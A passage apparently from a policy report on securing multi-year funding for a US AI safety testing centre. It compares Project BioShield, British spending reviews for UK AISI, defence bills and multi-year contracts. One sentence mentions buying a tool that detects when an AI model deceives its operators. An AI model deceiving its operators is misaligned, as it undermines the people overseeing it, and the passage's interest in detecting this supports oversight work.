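Project BioShield, which followed the anthrax letters of 2001, came closest to avoiding yearly appropriations. A new anthrax vaccine would have few customers other than the government, so companies would not develop one without knowing that the government would have the money to buy it when it was ready. Congress therefore set aside about $5.6 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013.

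The early record was poor. The largest contract, $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, went to a small company called VaxGen. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The original terms paid companies mainly on delivery, and small firms struggled to survive until then. Congress responded by creating BARDA, which pays companies during development. Congress also took more than $2 billion out of the fund, mostly for BARDA and research, because using a large unspent balance was easier than finding new money. The remaining $3.3 billion or so bought vaccines and drugs for the national stockpile.

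After the ten years ended, the fund went back to yearly appropriations and received about $255 million in 2014, less than half the original average of about $560 million a year.

An AI version of the fund would need something to buy. The government can specify a vaccine dose and refuse to pay if it does not work. Nobody can yet write an equally clear specification for a safe AI model, though it might be possible for narrower products, such as a secure system for testing models or a tool that detects when a model is deceiving its operators. The June draft contains a weaker version of this idea, prize competitions on subjects including how AI models reach their answers. The fund would fail if there were nothing worth buying for several years, since Congress would probably divert its money, as it did with BioShield. It would also do little to pay the permanent staff of a testing centre.

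### British multi-year settlements

The British Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The review of June 2025 covered running costs for three years and investment for four. UK AISI's £240 million would last about three and a half years at its present rate of £66 million a year, so the institute can offer staff longer contracts than an American centre that learns its budget each autumn or later.

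Parliament still approves the money every year, but the House of Commons has not refused a government spending request since 1919. The protection comes from the government's control of Parliament. No law binds the Treasury to its plan, so a new government, or the same one in trouble, can change it. In 2020 the pandemic led ministers to replace a planned multi-year review with a one-year one. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had promised them without setting aside the money. Ten months later it revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million.

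The United States could promise funding for the same number of years, but making it as secure would be harder. A president can publish a five-year plan for CAISSI, but Congress does not have to follow it. Congress could appropriate several years' money at once, as it did for BioShield, which would let the centre sign longer contracts. That would need a sum large enough to be worth protecting and a Congress willing to give up some control. The next British review is due in 2027, and a government short of money could cut AISI's budget then as easily as extend it.

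### Must-pass bills

A small item can survive inside a bill that Congress is unwilling to reject. The annual defence policy bill has become law every year since 1961, and it often includes measures that would never get a vote on their own. The House version for fiscal 2027 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon and a framework to speed up the military's adoption of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. But the defence policy bill authorizes programmes and doesn't fund them, so it could give CAISI legal standing without any money.

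Spending bills do not always provide much money for AI safety. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) covers the package that ended a partial shutdown in February 2026. Most of the AI items it lists are requests for reports and briefings, such as a Treasury report on its use of AI against money laundering.

Congress now gives CAISSI "up to" $10 million. Changing "up to" to "no less than" could help at no cost, because it would make that amount a minimum instead of a maximum. The centre would still have to win the same wording again the next year. A stopgap law, known as a continuing resolution, could also freeze its budget, as happens even to programmes with far stronger support. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the armed forces spent the whole of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time.

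The same committee has reservations about large one-off payments. The White House wanted to provide nearly $69 billion of defence money that way for fiscal 2027, but the senators moved it into the regular yearly budget. They wrote that progress needed steady increases and would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". A one-off grant to CAISSI after an incident would face the same problem.

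Long contracts partly protect defence spending from the yearly budget vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for multi-year purchases of nine kinds of missile and other munitions. Once the government signs such a contract, cancelling it can be expensive, and the manufacturer has a reason to defend it. CAISSI could sign similar five-year contracts with universities and testing firms. However, missiles change slowly enough for the buyer to know what it will want in the fifth year, while an AI test designed in 2027 might be useless by 2029. The contracts would have to pay for skilled teams and let the centre change their tasks, which would make it harder to tell whether the government was getting what it had paid for.
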